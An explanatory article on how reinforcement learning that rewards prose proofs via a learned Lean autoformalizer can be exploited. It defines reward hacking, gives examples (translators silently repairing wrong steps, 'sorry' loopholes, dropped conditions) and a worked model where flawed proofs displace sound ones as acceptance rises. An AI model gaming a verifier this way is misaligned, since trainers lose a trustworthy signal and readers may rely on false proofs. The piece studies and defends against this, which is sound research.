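# How reinforcement learning can exploit the translator between informal proofs and Lean

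## How prose is rewarded through a translator and a proof checker

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring what it writes and making high-scoring text more likely. In mathematics, this scoring can be automated if the text is in a formal language, because a proof assistant such as Lean can check every inference. But most mathematics is written in ordinary prose, which no program can check that way. One proposal uses two neural models. The first, the *policy*, writes a solution in English, and the second, the *translator* or *autoformalizer*, turns it into Lean code. Lean checks the code, and the policy receives a reward if the check succeeds.

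The translator is the weak point of this arrangement. Lean's check is dependable, but the translator is a learned model that makes mistakes, and training reinforces whatever passes. The policy may therefore learn to write prose whose translation passes the check, whether or not the prose is correct.

### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes by repeatedly sampling the next fragment of text from a probability distribution determined by its parameters. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a problem and writes an answer. A scoring procedure gives the answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters to make answers with high rewards more probable. The policy receives no correct solution during this process, so the reward is the only feedback. Training therefore strengthens any feature of the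 text that occurred together with a high reward, including features that nobody meant to encourage.

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, has worked well for both prose mathematics and formal proofs. For each problem the policy writes a group of G answers, which receive rewards r_1 to r_G. The algorithm then gives each answer an "advantage", in the form that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out:

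A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose that two of eight answers pass a check and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing answer about −0.6. If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would be about +2.6. If all eight had passed, or none, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the problem. GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of the second large network that older methods train to predict the expected reward. Two other terms in the objective limit how far a single update can move the policy and penalize drift from a reference model.

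### What a reward for mathematics can measure

The easiest reward to compute compares the final answer with an answer key. This comparison is reliable but doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), which introduces the step-checking method PRoSFI, reports results for a model trained on final answers alone. On the hard part of ProverQA, a benchmark of logic problems, the model got 91.31% of the answers right, but a GPT model acting as judge found only 21.97% of the reasoning sound. This reward can't be used at all for "prove that" problems, which have no final answer to compare.

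A second language model can grade the whole solution, or a process reward model (a network trained to score individual steps) can score each step. Both are learned proxies for correctness. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAGENTA* that such graders reproduce the failures of the models they grade and give good scores to plausible but wrong reasoning. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise identifies rewarding fluent but incorrect solutions as a central failure of training on process scores.

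The policy can also write Lean directly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes this approach, using reward signals from Lean alone without relying on natural language. This removes the translator and its errors, but the policy learns to write better Lean code, when the aim was a model whose English arguments a reader can follow and trust. The translator makes it possible to use Lean to check those arguments.

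### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which one can also state theorems and write proofs. People usually write the proofs with *tactics*, commands that build a piece of a proof automatically. According to Lean's language reference, each tactic produces a term in a core logical language, and a minimal kernel only checks these terms, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that one has to trust only the kernel, however complex the program that produced the proof. Lean therefore suits machine learning, because an unreliable neural network can propose thousands of proofs without making the ones that pass the check any less trustworthy.

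The kernel is a program, so it could contain bugs. To check it, Carneiro (2024) built *Lean4Lean*, a second complete checker that can verify all of mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, and runs 20 to 50% slower than the original. He also proved parts of the kernel correct.

A theorem can also look proved when it is not for more mundane reasons. The placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean compiles a file that contains it with only a warning, even though the axiom behind `sorry` can prove anything, according to Lean's reference. A script can also declare a new axiom that assumes what it should prove. According to Lean's guidance on validating proofs, how much checking a proof needs depends heavily on whether it is an honest attempt, which may contain mistakes, or a possibly malicious one that tries to mislead. A network in training has no motives, but the reward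 reinforces any output that passes the check, so the precautions for possibly malicious proofs make sense. Leang and colleagues run Lean inside a wrapper that rejects any submission whose theorem differs from the agreed one, or that uses `sorry`, a new axiom or a few other forbidden constructs.

With those precautions in place, the proof checker guarantees only that the formal proof proves the formal statement. Leang and colleagues use the term "soft certificate" for cases where a language model wrote that statement. The proof is sound relative to the statement, but the statement reflects the original problem only as far as the translation is faithful.

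### One proof through the loop

*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) uses a small example, which is to show that if 2x + 3 = 17 then x = 7. The policy writes, "From 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14, so x = 7."

The translator has two jobs. *Statement translation* turns the claim into a formal theorem, and *proof translation* turns the argument into a formal proof. A faithful result could look like this:

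```
theorem ex (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 17) : x = 7 := by
  have h1 : 2 * x = 14 := by linarith
  linarith
```

The first line declares x as a real number, names the assumption h and states the goal. The second line restates the policy's intermediate step in Lean and proves it with `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic. The third line finishes the proof. Lean accepts the file, so the policy receives a reward of 1.

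Now suppose the policy writes "2x = 16" and leaves the rest unchanged, which is the change Gui and colleagues make. A faithful translator copies the error into the second line, `linarith` fails there because the claim does not follow, and the reward is correctly 0. If the translator writes 14 instead, the file passes and the policy gets a full reward for a wrong proof. Gui and colleagues tested seven models and found that they often restored the original content in this way.

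The example also shows that a formal proof need not use the written argument. The final `linarith` can derive x = 7 directly from h, so Lean would still accept the file without the second line. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) observes that people who formalize mathematics automatically often leave the proof to a program that searches for any sequence of tactics that closes the goal. A successful search establishes that the theorem is provable, but not that the prose proved it.

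### What is exact and what is learned

Write x for the problem, y for the policy's text, T for the translator, and Lean(·) for the check, with value 1 if the code contains a complete proof and 0 if it does not. The reward is then

R(x, y) = Lean(T(x, y)).

The outer function, the proof checker, is exact. It always gives the same code the same verdict, and a verdict of 1 means the code is a valid formal proof. The inner function, the translator T, is learned. Many systems use one neural network to write the formal statement and another, a prover, to find the proof using the prose as a plan. T includes both.

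Translators usually sample their output, as the policy does, so the same text can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Training can raise the *acceptance rate*, the probability that Lean(T(x, y)) equals 1. The formula does not include the *soundness* of y, meaning that the written argument itself establishes the claim. Soundness affects the reward only to the extent that T turns sound prose into passing code more often than it does unsound prose.

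Lean(·) must also require a finished proof, because Lean can confirm that a statement is well formed without a proof, even if the statement is false, like "2 + 2 = 5". Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, use this weaker check to choose among candidate answers because current provers rarely succeed on a single attempt. They acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the chosen answer is correct. The check can be good enough for picking one answer from a ranked list, but a reward based on it would reinforce false statements as readily as true ones.

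### Where the formal theorem comes from

Loops of this kind come in two designs, and they fail differently. In one of them somebody fixes the formal theorem s before training starts, and only the proof passes through the translator:

R(x, y) = Lean(s, T_proof(s, y)).

Collections such as miniF2F, with 488 competition problems formalized by hand, can supply the theorems. The policy's text has no influence on s, so everything that earns a reward comes with a valid proof of the right theorem. But training problems are normally already known to be true, so the proof doesn't tell the trainer anything new about the theorem. The trainer wants to know whether this particular argument works, and that judgment depends on the learned translator. A *false acceptance*, which is a reward for a text that does not deserve one, here means rewarding a bad argument for a true theorem.

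In the other design the policy's own text helps to determine the statement:

R(x, y) = Lean(T_statement(x, y), T_proof(x, y)).

This is the natural choice when a problem asks for an answer. Lean cannot prove a question, so "What is x?" has to become "Show that x is 7", where the 7 comes from the policy. It is also natural for checking a solution step by step, with each step as a small theorem. But a translation mistake can then make a wrong claim provable. *Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) gives several ways this can happen. If the translator drops the condition that x is positive, the wrong answer x = ±2 can become right. If it produces contradictory assumptions, such as x > 0 and x < 0, any claim follows from them. If it reads the numbers in 1 − 2 + 3 as natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero, the sum comes to 3 instead of 2.

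The first design is clearly safer, but it requires formal statements, which can take a long time to write. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) recalls that a team of expert mathematicians on one celebrated Lean project needed a month to formalize the statement of a single key theorem. Fixing the statement in advance also helps only if the statement captures what is intended. In an experiment that did not involve prose, Tan used GRPO to train models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose compiler verifies code against a formal specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Although the checker was exact, part of this increase came from programs that satisfied weak specifications without doing the intended task.

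### From filtering answers to training on them

Checking prose by translation became practical once general language models could translate it at all. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) asked Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to translate 150 competition problems into Isabelle, another proof assistant. Hand inspection found 38 of the translations (25.3%) to be perfect. The most common problem was a mismatch between an informal concept and its formal definition. Another 26 translations had missing or inconsistent assumptions, which can make a wrong answer provable.

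Zhou and colleagues built the first well-known verification system on this ability and called it *Don't Trust: Verify*. A language model wrote 64 solutions to each problem. For each solution, the system added "Show that it is [answer]" to the end of the problem, using that solution's answer, and translated the result into an Isabelle theorem. It then translated the solution into a sketch of a formal proof and left the small steps to Isabelle's automated provers. The system chose the most common answer among the solutions that passed. Two filters were meant to remove bad statements. One replaced the theorem's goal with "False" and discarded the statement if the provers could still prove it, because that meant the assumptions were contradictory. The other prompted the language model to judge whether its own translation was faithful. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, majority voting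 without verification solved 67.2%. The system solved 71.4%, and 79.4% when GPT-3.5 translated the statements.

To measure how much of the gain came from checking the argument, the paper includes a test that leaves out the translated solution and has the automated provers try to prove the statement directly, so that only the answer is checked. In number theory, the score fell from 31.9% to 29.2%, against 23.7% for majority voting, so about two thirds of the gain over majority voting remained without the argument. In algebra, the gain was only one percentage point, and it disappeared. The written steps helped mainly where the provers were too weak to prove the statement alone. This suggests that the stronger the prover, the less a passed check reveals about the original prose.

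The system also accepted a solution if any of ten translation attempts succeeded. If the translator turns a wrong solution into provable code one time in twenty, ten independent attempts will get it accepted about 40% of the time. Voting among 64 solutions reduces the effect of these errors, but if acceptance were used as a reward, every wrongly accepted solution would be rewarded.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, moved from whole solutions to single steps and from Isabelle to Lean 4. Their system, SAFE, cuts a solution into steps and has GPT-4o write a Lean theorem for each. If a step transforms an inequality, the old inequality becomes the assumption and the new one the goal. A neural prover gets up to 16 attempts at each theorem, and the step ends in one of four states:

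- it needs no verification;
- translation failed;
- translation succeeded and the prover found a proof;
- translation succeeded but the prover found no proof.

A failed proof is ambiguous. The step may be wrong, the translator may have written an unprovable theorem for a correct step, or the prover may have run out of attempts. Liu and colleagues therefore use a very small recurrent network to score the whole sequence of states, rather than concluding from one failed proof that a step is wrong. They combine this score with the score of an ordinary process reward model.

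On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using the combined score to choose among five Llama 3.1 solutions gave a correct one 60.0% of the time. The process reward model alone reached 58.1% and the formal score alone 55.1%, compared with 49.1% for a single unselected solution. The Lean check therefore added information, but by itself it was less accurate than the best learned scorer. Liu and colleagues write that SAFE could in theory serve as a reward model in reinforcement learning, but that the computation it needs is an obstacle. Checking a step takes roughly four to eight times as many model queries as a process reward model needs, and GRPO would multiply that by the number of solutions in each group.

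Later work has tried to reduce the computation that translation needs and make it more reliable. Feng and Shi translate one candidate answer per problem and edit the answer in place to produce the other statements, which cuts calls to the translator about fivefold when there are eight candidates. MAGENTA, the system of Leang and colleagues, uses a judge between translation and proof to reject unfaithful statements, and sends failed attempts back either to the prover or to the model that wrote the solution. With it, four different models solved every problem in three recent competition sets. However, MAGENTA involves no training, and its judge is again a language model. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean, and experts judged the system unfaithful on 2% of correct steps but 18% of incorrect ones. This is a problem for a checker because the incorrect steps are the ones it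 has to translate exactly.

Work that adds formal checks to reinforcement learning for natural-language reasoning has so far tended to give the translator less to do. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) supplies the premises of each logic problem in both English and formal notation. The policy writes its argument as a list of structured steps. Each step names the earlier facts it depends on, its conclusion and the rule of logic it applies, and an automated solver tests whether the conclusion follows. A later step can rely on a conclusion only if it has passed this test. This leaves little room for translation errors, but the policy has to write in a format close to formal logic, and the free-form analysis it writes before the list is not checked.

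## What counts as exploiting the translator

A translator that turns wrong proofs into passing Lean code makes the reward unreliable, but this affects the policy only once the policy is trained on that reward. Exploitation means that the acceptance rate rises while soundness falls during training, because the policy moves toward texts whose translations are better than the texts themselves.

### Acceptance up, soundness down

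The measurable part comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward, which training optimizes, with a true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the average reward a policy earns. In a loop with a translator, J_proxy is the acceptance rate and J_true is the share of the policy's texts that are sound. If π is the policy at one point in training and π′ is the policy later on, the inequalities describe a run in which reward hacking has taken place.

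Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all randomized policies, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rates all policies equally. Hardly any learned reward meets that condition, but they also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. A list of a translator's mistakes therefore shows that exploitation is possible, but a training run is needed to show that it happens.

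Whether soundness has fallen depends on the starting point. Skalse and colleagues describe true reward rising, peaking and then dropping while the proxy keeps rising. Suppose soundness goes from 40% to 60% and ends at 50%, with acceptance rising throughout. The part of this run after the peak satisfies their inequalities. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs only if the optimized policy has a lower true reward than a base policy. If the base policy is the model before training, this run does not count as reward hacking, because 50% is more than 40%. That comparison is useful for deciding whether the training was worth doing, but the peak is a better reference point for detecting exploitation, because after it the policy earned more reward with worse proofs.

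The cause matters because soundness can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the translator improving on the text. Let A be the acceptance rate, F the share of all texts that are false acceptances, and M the share that are sound but rejected. The share of sound texts is then

S = A − F + M.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training against a faulty checker and mostly assumes that M is zero. Under that assumption, soundness can fall while acceptance rises only if false acceptances grow by more than acceptance does. Suppose acceptance doubles from 40% to 80% in each of two runs. In the first, the unsound share of accepted texts rises from 10% to 60%, so soundness falls from 36% to 32%. In the second, that share rises from 10% to 40%, so soundness rises from 36% to 48%, even though false acceptances grow from 4% to 32% of all texts. The second run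 doesn't meet the definition, but its numbers are still a reason to worry about where it was heading. In a small experiment that Moya and colleagues designed to be hackable, GRPO reached 99.4% acceptance with only 2.2% of answers correct.

Assuming that M is zero is generous to a translator. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall in the tests by Gui and colleagues, produced Lean that compiled and matched the text for only 26.4% of the reference solutions in MATH-500. A translator like that could leave much sound prose unrewarded, and GRPO makes unrewarded texts less likely whenever other answers in their group pass. Suppose A rises from 40% to 50%, F stays at 4%, and M drops from 30% to 10%. Soundness falls from 66% to 56% even though F hasn't changed. The policy has become worse at writing the kind of sound proof that the translator can't handle. This is a serious defect of the reward,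 but it isn't exploitation of charitable translation. A study that claims exploitation should therefore report false acceptances separately. Somebody has to read the texts to count them, since a sound text and a false acceptance get the same reward.

### Four things that resemble it

If a rewarded text would not have been rewarded with a perfectly faithful translator, it was rewarded because the actual translator departed from what the policy wrote.

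A translator's error on a fixed input also fails this test, but it involves no training. In twelve of the unfaithful translations that experts found in *LeanSide*, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose and multiplying matrices whose dimensions did not match. Lean could not compile the step, and the system's loop of compiling and retrying corrected it, although the prompt told the model to preserve students' mistakes. No reward had pushed those students toward slips that the system would repair. Exploitation requires both errors like these and training that makes the policy more often produce texts that trigger them.

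Cheating in Lean itself is a failure of the check. A policy could learn to write "the remaining case is similar" because the translator tends to turn that phrase into `sorry`. If the check accepts `sorry`, the policy earns a reward without a complete formal proof. This is reward hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but a mechanical rule like the one in Leang and colleagues' wrapper stops it. Such a rule doesn't stop a policy from exploiting the translator, because the resulting code is a complete and valid proof of some statement.

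A weak specification can reward poor work even when the translator makes no mistake. Suppose a problem asks for all real solutions of x² = 4, but the person who formalized it in Lean required only one number whose square is 4. The policy answers "x = 2" with a correct calculation, the translator renders it exactly, and the incomplete answer passes. The formal theorem needs repair, not the translator. Tan's programs that satisfied weak Dafny specifications are another example. But if the translator had produced the weak theorem from a correctly worded problem, the fault would be an unfaithful translation of the statement, which a policy could exploit.

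A policy that raises acceptance without lowering soundness has adapted honestly to the translator rather than exploited it, even if readers find its new style tedious. It may learn to state its assumptions, name its variables or put one inference in each sentence because the translator handles such prose better. Gui and colleagues found that rewording a correct proof can change whether a model formalizes it successfully, so some gains in acceptance will come from wording alone. But explicit prose can still be wrong, so a more explicit style is no evidence that a run is honest, and the definition requires measuring soundness separately.

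### What a false acceptance buys

What a policy can gain from a translator's errors depends on whether the formal theorem is fixed in advance or comes partly from the policy's own text.

When the theorem is fixed and true, only a bad argument can gain undeserved credit. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. Their wrong proof relies on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the wrong one is negative for some x ≥ −1, such as x = 0. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write their argument as a Lean proof that compiles, it found the correct factorization and returned a valid proof. In a training loop, the wrong proof would therefore have earned the full reward.

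Bastounis and colleagues also explain why this is likely when a translator keeps revising until Lean accepts the result. Lean will never accept a faithful translation of a false step, so a translator working on a wrong proof can succeed only by departing from the text.

If the translator's prover can establish the fixed theorem whatever the policy writes, there is nothing to exploit. Every text gets a reward of 1, so the policy learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, a constant reward isn't hackable. The policy can exploit the translator only if some texts pass more often than others for reasons other than soundness.

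When the text helps to determine the theorem, the policy can gain credit for a false or changed claim. Bastounis and colleagues construct a case in which a text defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution. The equation has a solution for every n, so no such number exists and every later statement about it is meaningless. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. If a translator uses this function, n becomes 0 and the later algebra compiles as a proof of a true statement about 0, even though the text falsely assumes that n exists.

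A translation can also lose a condition. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) translated a logic textbook with the help of AI agents. The agents left two conditions out of a rule for proving statements about all objects. One of these conditions prevents a proof from concluding that every object has a property just because one particular object has it. Lean accepted the rule's definition even though it allowed invalid inferences, so a policy could have earned credit for writing one.

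Errors of this kind do more harm than a bad argument for a true theorem, because a reader may act on the false conclusion. Gui and colleagues found that translators seem to copy changes to a statement more faithfully than changes to a proof, so they are less likely to repair a wrong claim than a wrong step. This is not reliable protection, because the policy can exploit the cases in which the translator fails.

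A long proof can involve both situations, because the main theorem may be fixed while the text determines the lemmas. Bastounis and colleagues examined the proof that OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem they found needs m + 5, so its estimate is weaker. They don't claim that the written lemma is false, but the Lean proof doesn't establish it. If a similar text earned a reward for its main theorem, the reward would also reinforce the unproved lemma.

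### Hard cases

A correct proof can pass because the translator wrote a different correct proof. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to formalize an argument that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative when A is a real symmetric matrix. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal. The Lean proof instead uses the symmetry of A to write the trace as a sum of squares. Since the written proof was correct, this is not a false acceptance, and a run that produced only such cases would not count as exploitation. The pass is still poor evidence that the written proof is correct, because the Lean proof would have been the same if the change of basis had contained a mistake.

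*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* sets a stricter standard for a faithful proof. A person or program divides the prose into steps that each make one assertion, and each assertion must appear in the formal proof, correctly translated and in the original order. Every proposition that a step cites must appear before that step. The Lean proof about the trace would fail this standard. The reward could require proofs to meet the standard, but then the policy would lose credit for some sound proofs because the translator rearranged them.

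Gaps are harder to judge. To test translators, Gui and colleagues delete the justification for a step and keep its result. In one example they remove the observation that (x − 3)² ≥ 0 and leave only "Hence x² − 6x + 10 ≥ 1". An expert can restore the missing line in seconds, but Gui and colleagues count a translator as unfaithful if it does so, because the original proof gave that reasoning explicitly. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* acknowledges that perfect faithfulness is impossible, because a formal proof has to fill some gaps, and that deciding which omissions are large enough to count is subjective. It reports finding 50 gaps and two wrong citations in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. Few mathematicians would think most of these make Euclid's proofs unsound.

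The definition still works despite this if the people measuring soundness choose an intended reader, decide before training what that reader can fill in, and judge early and late texts by the same standard. A policy that leaves out easy algebra throughout training hasn't changed, so it hasn't exploited the translator, but if a policy leaves out easy algebra at first and the central idea later, its texts have become less sound by any reasonable standard.

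The same approach works for a proof that only names the right lemma. For positive a and b, "by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means" is close to a complete proof that a/b + b/a ≥ 2, because applying the inequality to the two terms gives the result. For positive a, b and c, "by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality" is a correct hint for proving that a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2, but the reader still has to find the expressions to apply it to, which is most of the work. A strong prover may complete both proofs and earn the policy the same reward for each. If training replaces full arguments with hints of the second kind while acceptance rises, the policy is exploiting the translator, even if every sentence it writes is true. Checking that the formal proof uses the cited lemma would not prevent this, because the prover can use the lemma and still supply everything else.

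A policy can exploit the translator without intending to deceive anyone. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking only in terms of average rewards, and one of their examples has no intentions at all. It is an artificially evolved electronic circuit that was supposed to generate its own signals but picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Similarly, if a policy makes ordinary mistakes and the translator repairs some of them, training will make the repaired mistakes more common than the others. An investigator who searched the policy's private reasoning for a plan to cheat might find no mention of the translator, even in a run where acceptance rose and the proofs got worse.

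## Why training might find the translator's errors

The argument that training on a translator's errors will lower soundness has four premises:

1. The translator turns some unsound texts into Lean code that passes.
2. The policy sometimes writes such texts.
3. Such texts pass more often than sound ones, or cost less to write.
4. Nothing else in the reward separates them from sound texts.

### Objections to the premises

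In tests on fixed inputs, Gui and colleagues and *LeanSide* both found translators repairing errors in the text, which supports the claim that unsound texts can pass. But a repair earns a reward only if the finished code also passes Lean's check. Gui and colleagues counted repairs whether or not the code compiled, so their results are not rates of false acceptance. A text with several errors is also less likely to pass than a text with one, because the translator has to repair them all. If it repairs each error 40% of the time, independently, a text with three errors passes at most about 6% of the time.

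The policy also has to write a text before training can reinforce it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, notes that the policy can exploit a systematic error only if it can produce whatever triggers the error. Charitable translation is easy to trigger, because language models often make ordinary mathematical slips. A long run can also reward texts with rare triggers. If one text in 1,000 contains the trigger and 40% of those pass, a run that samples 100,000 groups of eight texts will reward about 320 flawed texts. On a problem that the policy can't otherwise solve, such a text is probably the only one in its group to pass, and GRPO then gives it an advantage of about +2.6, the highest possible in a group of eight.

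The claim that flawed texts pass *more often* than sound ones is the hardest to defend, because a translator that can repair a proof can presumably also translate the same proof without the error. This objection seems roughly right for two versions of one proof, but the policy's texts also differ in other ways, such as length and method. One may be a long, sound geometric argument that the translator can barely express in Lean, and another a short algebraic argument with a wrong sign that the translator corrects. The long argument has more steps that can fail, while a gap in a short text lets the prover use any argument that fills it.

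Flawed texts can also earn more reward by being shorter. Suppose sound and flawed texts both pass 25% of the time, a pass earns 1, and the reward subtracts 0.02 for every hundred words to discourage rambling. A sound proof of 300 words earns 0.19 on average, and a flawed one of 100 words earns 0.23. If the reward ignores length, this advantage disappears, except where a word limit cuts off the longer proofs.

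If flawed texts earn reward more often than sound ones, a trainer can try to reverse this by adding a second check to the reward. Checking the final answer won't help when a bad argument reaches the right answer, but a judge that compares the prose with the Lean code might. Suppose 25% of sound texts and 40% of flawed ones pass Lean, and the judge approves 90% of the sound texts that pass and 50% of the flawed ones. Then 22.5% of sound texts and 20% of flawed ones pass both checks, so sound texts are rewarded more often. An imperfect judge can therefore be good enough, as long as its error rates stay the same while the policy trains against it.

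### A worked example

A simple model shows what happens if the premises hold. Divide the policy's texts into kinds, and let p_i be the share of texts of kind i and a_i their acceptance rate. Training changes the shares according to

dp_i/dt = p_i (a_i − ā), with ā = Σ p_j a_j.

Here ā is the average acceptance rate. A kind of text becomes more common if its acceptance rate is above ā and less common if it is below.

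Suppose the policy starts with these three kinds:

| Kind of text | Starting share | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Flawed but repairable | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Hopeless | 0.3 | 0 |

The average acceptance rate at the start is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.19. The shares therefore begin to change at these rates:

- sound: 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.19) = +0.036
- flawed: 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.19) = +0.021
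- hopeless: 0.3 × (0 − 0.19) = −0.057

The share of sound texts increases more at first because they are six times as common as flawed ones. But relative to its size, the share of flawed texts grows three and a half times as fast.

The later shares follow from comparing two kinds at a time. The average ā cancels out of the comparison, which leaves

d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = a_i − a_j.

Each share is therefore proportional to its starting value times e^(a_i t), and dividing by the total gives

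p_i(t) = p_i(0) e^(a_i t) / Σ p_j(0) e^(a_j t).

At t = 4, the numerators are 0.6e^1 = 1.631 for sound texts, 0.1e^1.6 = 0.495 for flawed ones and 0.3 for hopeless ones. They add up to 2.426, so the sound share is 1.631/2.426 = 0.672. At t = 12, the numerators are 12.05, 12.15 and 0.30. They add up to 24.50, so the sound share is 0.492.

| Time | Sound | Flawed | Hopeless | Acceptance | Unsound share of accepted texts |
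|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.204 | 0.124 | 0.250 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.617 | 0.341 | 0.042 | 0.291 | 47% |
| 12 | 0.492 | 0.496 | 0.012 | 0.321 | 62% |

Soundness stops rising when the average acceptance rate reaches 0.25, the rate for sound texts. This happens when flawed texts are 5/3 as common as hopeless ones. They start at 1/3 as common, and the ratio grows as e^(0.4t), so the peak comes when e^(0.4t) = 5, at t ≈ 4.02. Before the peak, training mainly removes hopeless texts, so the shares of sound and flawed texts both grow. Afterwards, few hopeless texts remain, and flawed texts replace sound ones. Soundness drops below its starting value at about t = 8.6, and in the long run only flawed texts remain.

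Someone watching only the acceptance rate would see steady improvement. Between t = 4 and t = 12, acceptance rises by seven percentage points while false acceptances grow from 8% to 20% of all texts, so the fall in soundness comes from exploitation.

The numbers are invented, and a unit of t doesn't correspond to a fixed number of training steps. The update rule, the replicator equation, is also a simplification. Hennes (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, describes it as a well-studied model from evolutionary game theory. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax policy, which turns adjustable scores into probabilities, closely resembles this equation but doesn't quite match it. Natural gradient ascent, which measures step size by how much the probabilities change, does match it.

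With one score for each kind of text, ordinary gradient ascent would raise the scores in the example at the rates calculated above, 0.036 for sound texts and 0.021 for flawed ones, so the gap between them would widen at first. This delays the fall in soundness but doesn't prevent it, because the sound texts' score starts to drop once average acceptance passes 0.25, while the flawed texts' score keeps rising. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, multiplies all the rates in the model by the same factor, so it changes the speed of training but not its path.

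### Why the order of acceptance rates matters

At the start of the example, the translator accepts 25% of sound texts and 10% of unsound ones (flawed and hopeless combined). In an evaluation that reported only these two figures, the translator would look like a useful filter, even though training on it eventually destroys soundness.

Now suppose the translator accepts 20% of flawed texts, 20% of hopeless ones, and still 25% of sound ones. It accepts twice as many unsound texts as before, but soundness never falls and reaches 73% at t = 12, because sound texts now pass most often. A translator's overall error rate therefore doesn't determine whether training on it is safe. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from experiments on arithmetic, where the outcome depended on which wrong answers passed rather than how many.

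The average for sound texts can be misleading too. Suppose the sound texts in the original example come in two styles. Most of them, 0.5 of all texts, pass 20% of the time, while the rest, 0.1 of all texts, pass 50% of the time. Sound texts still pass 25% of the time on average, and flawed ones 40%. But soundness now rises throughout and reaches 79% at t = 12, because the kind of text that passes most often is sound. The long-run outcome depends on which kind of text the translator accepts most often, among those the policy can write. If a policy can learn to write sound proofs in a style that the translator handles well, it may do that instead of exploiting the translator's errors.

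On a hard problem, the policy may not write any sound proofs. Training then rewards only flawed proofs that the translator accepts, even if it would have accepted every sound one. This can't reduce the share of sound proofs on that problem, which was already zero, but the danger is that the policy learns to write flawed proofs for problems it could have solved properly.

A policy can't exploit a translator that accepts every text for a fixed theorem, or one that ignores the written proof and succeeds only some of the time. Every kind of text then has the same acceptance rate, so every a_i − ā is zero and the shares don't change. Sampled rewards still vary, but this noise doesn't favor any kind of text. The reward gives no information about the argument's quality, so it doesn't push the policy toward good or bad arguments. A length penalty would change this by favoring the shortest of these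 equally accepted texts, and the policy would learn to write almost nothing.

Training can therefore exploit the translator through acceptance rates only if the translator's output depends on the text but doesn't follow it faithfully. This requirement reflects the difference between proving a theorem and translating its written proof, which Gui and colleagues call separate objectives.

### When errors pass no more often than sound texts

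In the worked example, two kinds of text with equal acceptance rates keep the same ratio forever, but real training can behave differently. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) discusses two competing accounts of the errors a verifier accepts. In one, the trained model inherits them from the model before training, and in the other, training amplifies them.

The argument for inheritance assumes that each text either always passes or always fails, and that training multiplies its probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. The probabilities of all passing texts then grow by the same factor, so training filters out failing texts without changing the proportions among passing ones. At the start of the worked example, 15% of all texts are sound and pass, and 4% are flawed and pass. Removing every failing text would raise the share of sound texts from 60% to 0.15/0.19 =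 79%, and the remaining 21% would be inherited errors.

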